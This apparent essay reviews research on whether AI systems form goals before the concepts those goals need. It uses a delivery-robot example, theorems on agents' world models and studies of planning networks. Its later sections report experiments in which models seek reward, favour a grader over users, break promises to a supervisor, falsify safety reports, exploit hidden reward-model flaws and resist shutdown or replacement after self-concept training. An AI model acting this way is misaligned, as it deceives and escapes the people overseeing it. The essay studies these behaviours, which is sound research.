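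Their more serious problem is how finely to describe a goal. Suppose a list of conditions p₁, …, pₙ describes a system's goal. Adding another condition, pₙ₊₁, gives a slightly narrower goal, and the system's behaviour may not show which of the two it has. For the robot, the shorter list might be "the light is on", and the longer one "the light is on and the dock is free". The problem is harder still for a system that interacts with others. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

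Looking inside a network may not help if it contains no representation of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that mice needn't represent a goal explicitly to reach it. They say that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a chosen model fits the system, and they recommend watching how behaviour develops in simulations. But once two models and a set of situations are fixed, which model predicts better is a matter of fact. The choice of situations makes it difficult to say when a goal formed.

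### Dating a goal that several descriptions fit

Suppose engineers want to know in which week the robot acquired a goal about stored energy. They have complete records of its behaviour, D, and two hypotheses, that it pursues the light and that it pursues charge. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing D = odds before × P(D | light) / P(D | charge).

In training, the light is on exactly when the battery has enough charge, so both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds never change, however long the engineers watch. If they report that the goal about energy arrived in week three, they are choosing how to describe the records. A colleague could describe the same records in terms of the light, without mentioning energy.

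Even on this view, there are limits on when a goal could have formed. The network can't have a goal about charge as such before it contains any information that bears on charge. Once the robot reliably chooses a charging dock over one that is merely lit, it has the goal. Between those points there may be no exact date on which the goal forms, just as there is no exact date on which a man goes bald.

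### What interventions can separate

The reply to this view is that engineers can change a network's situation as well as watch its behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants either a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the same yellow cheese and a small pink one. In a maze with only the yellow cheese, both goals would lead to the same behaviour. Adding the blue and pink cheeses would show which goal the rat has.

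The engineers can likewise offer the robot a choice between a light-only dock and a charge-only dock, and so distinguish two goals that years of watching could not. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot with either goal picks the matching dock 90% of the time. Each choice of the lit dock then multiplies the odds that its goal is light by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and three in a row multiply them by 729.

Comparing two hypotheses can also mislead, because one will usually fit the data better than the other even if both fit poorly. If the robot chooses the lit dock six times out of ten, the odds in favour of light rise 81-fold. But a robot pursuing the light would produce exactly that split only about 1% of the time, compared with about 21% for one choosing at random. Interventions can therefore support the view that there is no definite goal as well as refute it. If the robot follows the light in one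 corridor, the position of the dock in another and nothing consistent in a third, no single goal describes it well. Researchers have run preference tests of this kind on agents trained in mazes.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes theories on which a state's content depends on what causes the state from theories on which it depends on what the state is used for. Engineers can also test what a unit is used for by changing its activity and watching what follows. If switching on a unit sends the robot to the dock even when the light is off, that unit helps control the trip.

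Editing the unit shows that it affects the robot's behavior, but not what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates two meanings of "feature", the internal activity that carries a content and the content it carries. A scientist who made a frog snap by stimulating the right neurons would have found the state whose content Millikan and Neander disagree about, but would not have settled their disagreement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a state's causal role can fix its content, but its example assumes that some inputs and outputs already have content. To learn whether the robot's unit responds to light or charge, the engineers still have to vary the light and the charge.

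Edits can also be hard to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that networks are highly redundant, so a behaviour may survive the removal of a feature that normally drives it, and that one piece of activity can represent several things. An edit that leaves the behaviour unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

### Candidates the network cannot tell apart

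Interventions show what the behaviour depends on, but they don't settle which goal to attribute to the network when it can't distinguish two cases. Suppose the robot drives to a faulty dock that is lit but has no current. One engineer concludes that the robot wants the light. Another says that it wants charge and was misled by the light. Repeating the test won't decide between these explanations.

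The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a similar case. Creatures called kimu evolve a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see red things. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the brain state for that reason alone. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry towards it. Pietroski takes this to show that the state represents red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts that on her theory it means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf.

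Both sides can agree about what the kimu will do. The description in terms of red is better for predicting their behaviour, because it covers the flag without adding that the kimu have made a mistake. The same reasoning favours saying that the robot follows the light. But this is a reason to prefer these descriptions only for prediction. Someone explaining why the robot's behaviour succeeded in training would have a reason to mention charge.

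Later learning might seem to show what an earlier state meant. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks that follow the pop of a BB gun, because swallowing pellets is unpleasant. If the state that specks triggered in it had meant only "speck", the frog would now be missing some specks, and it would be odd to call that an improvement. Bergman concludes that the state was about flies or edible things all along. This conclusion is very close to the claim that a goal lay dormant in a network until better concepts revealed it.

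Bergman also reports Peter Schulte's objection that the state's content may simply have changed as the frog learned. The objection is stronger for networks, because the frog's own discomfort corrects it, whereas engineers choose the score that corrects a network. If the engineers start deducting points whenever the robot waits at a dead dock, it may learn to check for current. That would show what the engineers now reward, but would be poor evidence that the robot had wanted charge in its first weeks.

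## How much of a world model goal-directed behaviour requires

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. An agent can look at its surroundings, react and look again, without ever learning how they work. If very capable agents can operate like this, a network could learn to pursue distant outcomes through reactions alone, and there would be little reason to expect its world model to form before its goals. The view that the concept must come first can be true only if Brooks is wrong at some level of competence. Recent theorems show roughly where that level is, at least in simple worlds.

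### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The central result is in *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt. They consider a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. If the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with some fixed probability P. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

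The simplest goal is to bring about a state immediately, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number that the agent has to achieve in order. For the delivery robot, "collect the parcel, take it to room 12 and return to the dock" has depth 3, however long the corridors are. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can, and its depth is then that of the alternative with the most sub-goals.

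The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem applies to agents that meet such a standard for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

The proof uses the agent's choices between pairs of sub-goals. Suppose the contacts on the robot's dock catch with probability 0.7 each time it backs in. The engineers let it either turn left and then try to make the contacts catch at most k times in ten attempts, or turn right and try to make them catch more than k times. When k is 6, turning left has a 35% chance of success and turning right 65%, so the best possible robot turns right. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it turns left. An observer who didn't know the probability of a catch could see the switch at 7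 and estimate that probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. The observer needs to see only the robot's first turn each time, not the inside of its network.

A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, the robot can choose the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The switch could then come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

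By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole model. Theorem 1 limits the error in each estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first turn adds one, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. For δ = 0 the bound is therefore √(P(1 − P)/N), which is the standard error of a probability estimated from N coin tosses. When P is 0.5, the theorem gives these limits:

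| Goal depth n | Attempts N | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5001 | 2500 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5001 | 2500 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

At depth 3 the guarantee is empty if the true probability is 0.5, because it allows an error of 0.5 and no estimate can be further off than that. At depth 5001 it is surprisingly strong, since even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode the probability to within about 0.03.

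The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose a supervisor presses the stop button on 1% of the robot's trips past her desk. At depth 51 with δ = 0, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability of a press. A robot could meet the theorem's standard and still act as if presses never happen. Early in training, an event like human intervention could easily be this rare.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, with ten agents for each amount. For the least experienced agents, with goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. For the most experienced agents, with goals of depth 200, the average error was 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about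 them, but the procedure still worked fairly well.

Deeper goals made little difference to the least experienced agents, whose average error was still 0.155 at depth 600. Their own estimates of the probabilities were probably too poor for more questions to help. Richens and colleagues built all the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find an existing model. It is not evidence that an agent designed without a model will develop one.

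### One step ahead, or one goal

Theorem 2 covers agents that are perfect at goals they must achieve with their next action, but need not be competent beyond that. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on the probabilities of what its actions lead to. If a door closes with the same probability whatever a robot does, every action is equally good, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whether the door closes always, never or half the time. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't rule out that its environment is like this.

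A one-step agent still has to know which action gives the best chance of the outcome, but not how good that chance is or what will happen next. To swerve from an approaching hand, the robot needs only the information that turning works better than going straight. The same is true of the reflex stage in shard theory, when a baby grabs at any juice pouch it sees.

Neither theorem covers the robot's early goal of reaching its dock. The goal has depth 1, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply, and the trip takes many steps, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply either. In the kind of world the theorems describe, the robot may not need to know anything to achieve this goal, because there is no deadline and a robot moving at random is certain to reach the dock eventually.

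The same is true of most of the work in the proof of Theorem 1. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) shows that once the agent has picked the likelier alternative, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, so it uses its knowledge only for that first choice. The agent therefore has to know the probabilities because it must repeatedly choose between options with different odds. A network that pursues one goal in one building faces few such choices. A deadline or a small battery would make wandering a bad strategy, and the robot would then have to know something about the route, though neither theorem determines how much.

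### When the wiring changes

An older theorem concerns agents whose environment changes while their goal stays fixed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision and has a known measure of success. Experimenters change the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable or hiding part of what the agent normally sees, and tell the agent what they have changed. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible after every change in a large set, an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success can be worked out from its decisions. This holds for almost all problems of this type, and the model's error falls to zero as the agent's performance approaches the best possible.

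In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. A hidden factor determines which one works. To add numbers to his example, suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients with the factor, treatment B cures a share q of patients without it, and neither helps anyone else. Experimenters gradually raise the proportion α of patients who have the factor. A perfect agent switches from B to A when 0.8α = q(1 − α). If it switches at α = 1/3, the experimenters can infer that treatment B cures 40% of patients without the factor.

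A thermostat would fail this kind of test. As Levine points out, if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room it used to warm. It worked only because the wiring stayed the same. An agent that kept succeeding through many such changes would need to know what each mechanism does.

Under the two theorems, the delivery robot needs different knowledge. If it knew only that its light and its battery charge change together, it could plan perfectly for any goal in its usual building, without knowing which controls the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The robot would have to know that the charge controls the light to choose well after someone rewires the dock, or to pursue stored energy when the light is misleading.

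The causal theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program classifies a picture. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), later work has extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect it.

### When the agent sees only part of the world

Real networks rarely observe their whole environment, and many choose actions partly at random. Cifuentes extends Theorem 1 to both cases, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent could achieve a failure rate of exactly one half by tossing a coin between the two alternatives every time, which would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomise, goals with just two alternatives are enough to recover the model, and the error then falls faster as the goals get deeper.

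This extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot could pick the likelier alternative, wander about and achieve its goal without finding out. This is possible because the theorem defines success by the true state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if the goals are instead about what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

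That exception may describe early goals better than the theorem does. A robot whose goals are all about seeing green has to learn how its actions affect the camera image. It needs information about the charge only if the charge helps it predict the image, so even excellent performance wouldn't show that it had a concept of stored energy.

It might still have to track something closely related. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent that sees only part of the state can perform well on average only if its memory separates situations with different likely futures. The results cover agents that act partly at random, and they don't require an agent to succeed at every goal. If the robot's light goes out sooner after a day of heavy parcels, and the robot has to decide whether to make one more delivery, its memory will need to contain something that varies with the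 charge, such as a rough count of recent trips. That count would carry information about stored energy, but might be useless for reasoning about a spare battery or the building's power supply.

Most of these theorems also assume that someone tells the agent its goal. *General agents contain world models* treats the goal as an input, like a typed instruction, whereas training builds the robot's goals into its parameters. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies an agent that sees only its own history and has to infer what situation it is in. Any model of the world must then be in the agent's memory, and researchers need further conditions to be sure they can read it out.

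### From competence to goals and concepts

These results support the view that the concept must come first when a network already pursues its goal well. A network that could gain resources in many different settings, through long sequences of steps, would almost certainly contain a good deal of information about how its actions affect those resources. But a dormant goal is one that the network can't yet pursue well. The theorems apply only to competent networks, so they can't show whether a dormant goal was there before the knowledge.

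The theorems also don't address how a network divides up the world. The researcher chooses the set of states, and both the goals and the recovered model are defined in terms of it. The model may therefore refer to stored energy only because the researcher described the robot's world that way. Levine asks whether two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind might use concepts that humans can't express. There are partial answers for variables that meet certain conditions, but the theorems about agents don't show that a network's variables meet them.

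The information in a policy also doesn't have to take the form of concepts. Like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, a table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy Theorem 1 without containing any concept of docks or batteries. But the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes points out, so no real network could store such a table. A network that is competent at very many goals probably uses something more compact, and reusable concepts are a likely candidate. This is a practical argument, though, and it is weak for a network early in training that can do only a few things.

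The procedure is also hard to apply to a trained-in goal, because Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices by assuming that they know its goal. Other researchers infer the goal by assuming that they know the model. According to Levine, inferring both from behaviour requires further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model lead to the same actions. That is why the robot's trip to the lit dock that had no current fitted both a goal of light and a goal of charge.

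Finally, knowledge can be patchy. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect an agent to know its whole environment, and that a worst-case guarantee can fail because of a single weak spot that hardly matters for most tasks. It gives the example of web tasks, where success often depends on one critical step, such as logging in. A network early in training is likely to have even patchier knowledge. The delivery robot might know a great deal about docking and nothing about lifts, so it makes more sense to ask whether it has a particular concept than whether it has a world model.

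### A network that learned to plan

Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban show how one kind of network acquires and uses knowledge of the effects of its actions. In the version researchers used, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays the game well without a built-in world model or planning algorithm. It does better if it has to wait a few steps before its first move, which gives it more time to compute. This looks like planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might have the same effect.

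Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes that read the network's internal activity did far better than probes that read only the board. The decoded directions usually joined up into routes between boxes and targets. As the network computed, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network often replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

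Bush and colleagues then edited the network's plans in 200 levels they had built, each with a short path and a long path for the player. Along the short path they added the activity pattern for "the player will never step here", and at the start of the long path they added the pattern for stepping onto it. The network then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. Similar edits to the planned routes of boxes worked in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% for random patterns. The network therefore had concepts of the future effects of its actions and used them to choose, as the stricter, representational reading of a goal requires.

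To find out when this ability appeared, the researchers saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The two concepts formed mostly near the start of training and improved slightly after that. Extra time to compute began to help the network during the same period, but helped reliably only once the concepts in its last layer were well developed. These results fit the toy calculation with two weights, in which a concept and its influence grow together, and count against the idea that the network learned to plan first and acquired the concepts later.

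The evidence on timing has some gaps. The probes predict the network's future moves, and a barely trained network probably moves erratically, so low early scores may partly reflect unpredictable behaviour. The network also received a symbolic description of each square instead of a picture, so it had little to learn about recognising boxes and targets. No copy of the network was saved during the first million steps, so any reflexes that formed then would have gone unobserved.

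Short-sighted habits can also persist alongside planning. In another 200 levels, the obvious move was to push a nearby box onto a nearby target, but this blocked a corridor the player needed. The fully trained network solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, but solved the vast majority when it had extra steps to compute first. A network can therefore have the concepts it needs for a good plan and still follow a cruder tendency when it has little time to compute.

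Theorem 1 doesn't imply that this network had to learn a model, because the network had only one task. It probably learned to plan because the levels varied and mistakes were often irreversible. Bush and colleagues also found some signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether networks with a general design learn to plan in less puzzle-like environments.

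### What would settle the question

The best test would be to train a simulated delivery robot from camera images and save copies of the network frequently from the start of training. In buildings it hadn't seen, the researchers would give each copy a choice between a lit dock that doesn't charge and an unlit dock that does. They would also look for information about charge inside the network, and edit it to see whether the robot's choices changed. They would need to try several search methods, because a single probe can easily miss this information. If the robot consistently chose charge in new buildings before the researchers could find the information, this would be a serious problem for the view that the concept must come first. If the choices and the information always appeared together, the view would hold for goals that a network can act on, though not necessarily for dormant ones.

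Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world one can recover from an agent whose goals concern only its observations. A theorem that answered this would also help. For understanding early goals, the most useful version would cover an agent with a single such goal, a deadline, and varying surroundings. It would show how long a robot can succeed by following its light before it has to represent what the light indicates.

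## Whether earlier dispositions attach to concepts learned later

The delivery robot learned to swerve from hands before it had any concept of oversight. Once it acquires the concept, it might start avoiding everything the concept covers, such as audits and remote shutdowns, or it might still avoid only hands. Researchers can test this by training a behaviour into a network, teaching the network something new, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this test, but in most of them the network learned a new fact about something it already had a concept of.

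### Concepts that come before goal training

Wheaton assumed that a language model learns the concepts it needs in pretraining, before developers reward it for anything else. Some developers have published copies of their models from many points in pretraining, so other researchers can now check this assumption.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such copies from four families of models on 91 simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between one model's order and another's. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage. Logic and simple world knowledge, such as a country's currency, came later, and multi-step arithmetic later still. The models mostly learned individual skills before tasks that combined them. The order was consistent when Liu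 and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fixed level of accuracy, but not when they used a fraction of each model's best score.

A model may have a concept before it can use it in a task, so other researchers look inside the network. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had early copies of the model OLMo-3-7B write about a character who wants to harm people and about one who doesn't. They took the difference between the network's average internal activity in the two cases and added it to the activity while the network wrote something else. This made the text more malicious after only 0.22% of pretraining. The direction of the difference kept changing, and the earliest versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one), but early versions still worked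 when added to the finished model's activity. Other concepts change during pretraining too. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the internal features of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, at three points in pretraining, and reports that detectors for particular word pieces develop into detectors for groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs.

A concept related to supervision also seems to form before goal training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that, after pretraining, two OLMo-3 models already distinguished internally between talking to a real user and talking to an AI evaluator. Fine-tuning on example answers sharpened this distinction, and later training hardly changed it. But the effect of artificially strengthening it on how often the models mentioned a test grew with each later stage of training. This resembles the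 case in the toy calculation where a concept exists first and gains influence later. However, the researchers checked the distinction by comparing real chats with benchmark questions, which also differ in topic and style.

These concepts are general. Pretraining text can teach a model what people, money and supervision are, but it can't describe the habits of a grader that the developers haven't built yet. A model has to learn about its own grader, overseers and training run later, partly from the rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes what Anthropic found when it trained Claude Fable 5 with reinforcement learning. The model's internal distinction between tasks that were easy and hard to cheat on grew during training, and steering the model away from its representation of the grader lowered its reward. So a language model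 typically begins goal training with a general concept of a grader, and learns about its particular grader as its dispositions form.

Even within pretraining, it is hard to tell whether a concept or its influence on predictions comes first. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech, through 19 copies of each of two Pythia models saved during pretraining. They measured how easily a probe could read each concept and how strongly the prediction error depended on the directions that encode it. This dependence first peaked before the probe's ability to read the concept improved fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger.

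The toy calculation with two weights gives the same order even when neither influence nor the concept comes first, so the order alone doesn't establish that influence does. If both weights start at 0.1, the error's dependence on the concept unit, w(1 − wc), peaks at step 20. The concept grows fastest just after step 23, measured on the logarithmic time scale that Wang and colleagues used.

A disposition can also appear before the pattern of cases it applies to. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces how models come to defer to users. In OLMo-3 7B, one measure of this deference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when data containing instructions entered the training mix. But the pattern of questions on which the model deferred still had little in common with the finished model's pattern, most of which fine-tuning produced later. This is consistent with a crude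 tendency whose scope is settled later, but fine-tuning may instead have taught a new pattern independent of the earlier tendency.

### What maze agents keep from their first goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one goal and then another. The agents saw images of small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object, such as a red cross. The 12 possible objects came in three colours and four shapes, and 12 agents learned to seek one object each. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from eight red or black objects, which gave them another 96 agents, for a total of 108. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

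Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. For each agent, they then gave every object a score similar to a chess rating. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

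This is some evidence against the view that networks like these have no definite goals, because an agent that chose erratically would be hard to predict from a single list of scores. But the agents had already trained for millions of steps on a clear task, and their preferences may be little more than a liking for things that look like past goals.

Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals did share a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and valued the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young reproduce both effects with a model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, training raises both features of the current goal equally until they add up to 2:

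| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, red keeps its value because the second stage contains no red objects, so nothing lowers it. Black gains only 0.5 because the cross already supplies half of the required total. The order of the stages therefore determines which colour the agent prefers. Brown and Young found such order effects, but they were small overall, and a version of the model that left out order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others, because shape generally mattered more to these agents than colour.

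Old values block new ones, which is a reason to doubt that an early goal will attach to a later concept by default. Byrnes described the same effect in "finders keepers" learning.

The maze experiment demonstrates persistence. It didn't test for reinterpretation, because the agents could see colours and shapes from the start, and the second stage gave them another goal rather than a better understanding of the first. They met green objects and unfamiliar shapes only in the tests, where they could respond only to how these resembled familiar things. Experimenters could test for reinterpretation by training an agent to seek red objects, teaching it that those objects are keys, and then seeing whether it seeks keys of other colours. Brown and Young also used a single network design and trained each agent only once, so their results may not carry over to very different networks.

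In language models, too, whether an early value survives seems to depend on later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness substantially weakened a concern for animals that earlier training had instilled, while training on code left it largely intact.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about a grader after the models' dispositions had formed. They used four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. A model that tries to please users behaves identically to one that tries to please its grader as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to bring the two aims into conflict.

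They fine-tuned each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. Another set reversed the two preferences. Let R be the share of the model's answers that use comprehensions. The measure is then

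gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than it follows the users. The documents had to cover both parties' preferences because in earlier trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with ln(R / (1 − R)), so that rates near 0% or 100% don't hide a strong effect.

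They repeated the procedure with two other matters of style, quotation marks and error handling. They also added two authorities, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They fine-tuned 36 models from each copy of o3, one for each combination of six pairings of authorities, three matters of style and two directions. They then gave these models 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later copies followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. For all three pairings with the grader, the estimated probability of an increase between the first copy and the last rounded to 1.000. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was much clearer on some tasks than on others. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, for example, the estimated probability that the last copy favoured the grader over users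 more than the first copy did was 17%.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model could finish its task only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool, and then using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The first two columns of figures show how often the model broke its promise, and the last gives the gap in log-odds, worked out from those rates:

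| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late copy had broken its promise about as often as it did when the grader rewarded finishing. One explanation is that it already expected graders to reward finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify a safety report, produced the same pattern.

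To validate the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one authority, and checked whether the gap identified that authority. It usually did, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests through training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On short Python tasks, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

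The trend in o3 could have other explanations. The late copy mentioned the documents' contents in its reasoning more often than the early one. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a preference, there was still very likely an increase, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this left very few answers from the early copy, at most 1.1% on each of the ten sets of tasks they had added to their original four. Longer reasoning didn't explain the trend, and all four copies answered direct questions about the documents accurately. The evidence comes from a single reinforcement learning run, and the researchers normally trained only one model for each setting.

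The late copy's choices reversed when the grader's supposed preference did, which would not happen if it simply had a fixed habit of writing comprehensions. Its choices therefore depend on something like "whatever the grader rewards", and it learned what that was from documents it read afterwards. This is good evidence for role-defined goals, because the disposition existed before the copy read the documents, and the copy applied the new information without being rewarded for doing so. The increase over the run suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the dependence.

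It is less clear how the disposition arose. The model may have begun with narrow habits, such as making tests pass, and generalised them into pleasing graders, or training may have given more influence to a concept of a grader that the model already had. The experiment also can't separate the two mechanisms that Kokotajlo and Wheaton discussed, because the documents updated the model's beliefs whether or not it would have looked for the information itself. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal, like Carlsmith's coin collector.

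### Preferences a model had only read about

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately created a disposition of this kind. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. Afterwards it also exploited the other five much more often, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

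The model had read about those five flaws before it learned to exploit any, so its behavior on them is weak evidence about how it treats information that arrives later. In a second, more relevant test, Marks and colleagues gave the finished model several news articles and asked a question about one of them. A different article reported a new flaw, such as an excessive preference for blocks of code. The model tended to exploit the new flaw in its answer. It was less likely to adopt a preference that an article attributed to someone else, such as mathematicians. This difference was almost absent before the model learned to exploit the 47 flaws.

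Marks and colleagues call this a *de dicto* desire, a philosophical term for wanting whatever fits a description. The model pursued whatever reward models rate highly, and chocolate was only one example. The variety of the training probably helped, because the 47 flaws had little in common except that reward models rated them highly. That description may therefore have been the simplest thing to learn. The delivery robot's training had no such variety, since there was only one green light to follow.

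Models can also acquire a disposition from documents without an earlier one to build on. In the same year, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that portrayed Claude as an AI that often games its reward but contained no demonstrations (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). In the largest model, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents saying that Claude never games its reward lowered the rate to 3.5%. More realistic training afterwards removed nearly all of the most harmful effects and weakened the rest.

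These documents described how Claude behaves, so the models may simply have acted out the description. Højmark and colleagues kept such descriptions out of their own documents for this reason.

One follow-up by Hu and colleagues comes close to showing a dormant goal. They took models that showed very little reward-seeking after fine-tuning for helpfulness and trained them in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, but the models earlier trained on documents about a reward-gaming Claude sought reward substantially more than the others. The documents therefore had a lasting effect that had hardly shown in the models' behaviour. That effect could have been a goal, but it could equally have been knowledge that made reward-seeking easier to learn.

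### Changing what "I" refers to

A role can also concern the model itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on dialogues that defined what the word "I" refers to when the model uses it. Depending on the version, the model learned that it was a file of parameters, the program currently running, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. Hao and Ho removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish or implied an action.

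The models then responded to proposals to replace or delete one of these things. Each version became more likely to reject a proposal that would end whatever it identified with, by 52 percentage points for the running program, 45 for the parameters, and 8 for the goal. Resistance to other changes mostly fell, so the training had redirected the models' self-protection rather than increased it overall. Versions that identified with their parameters accepted a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model.

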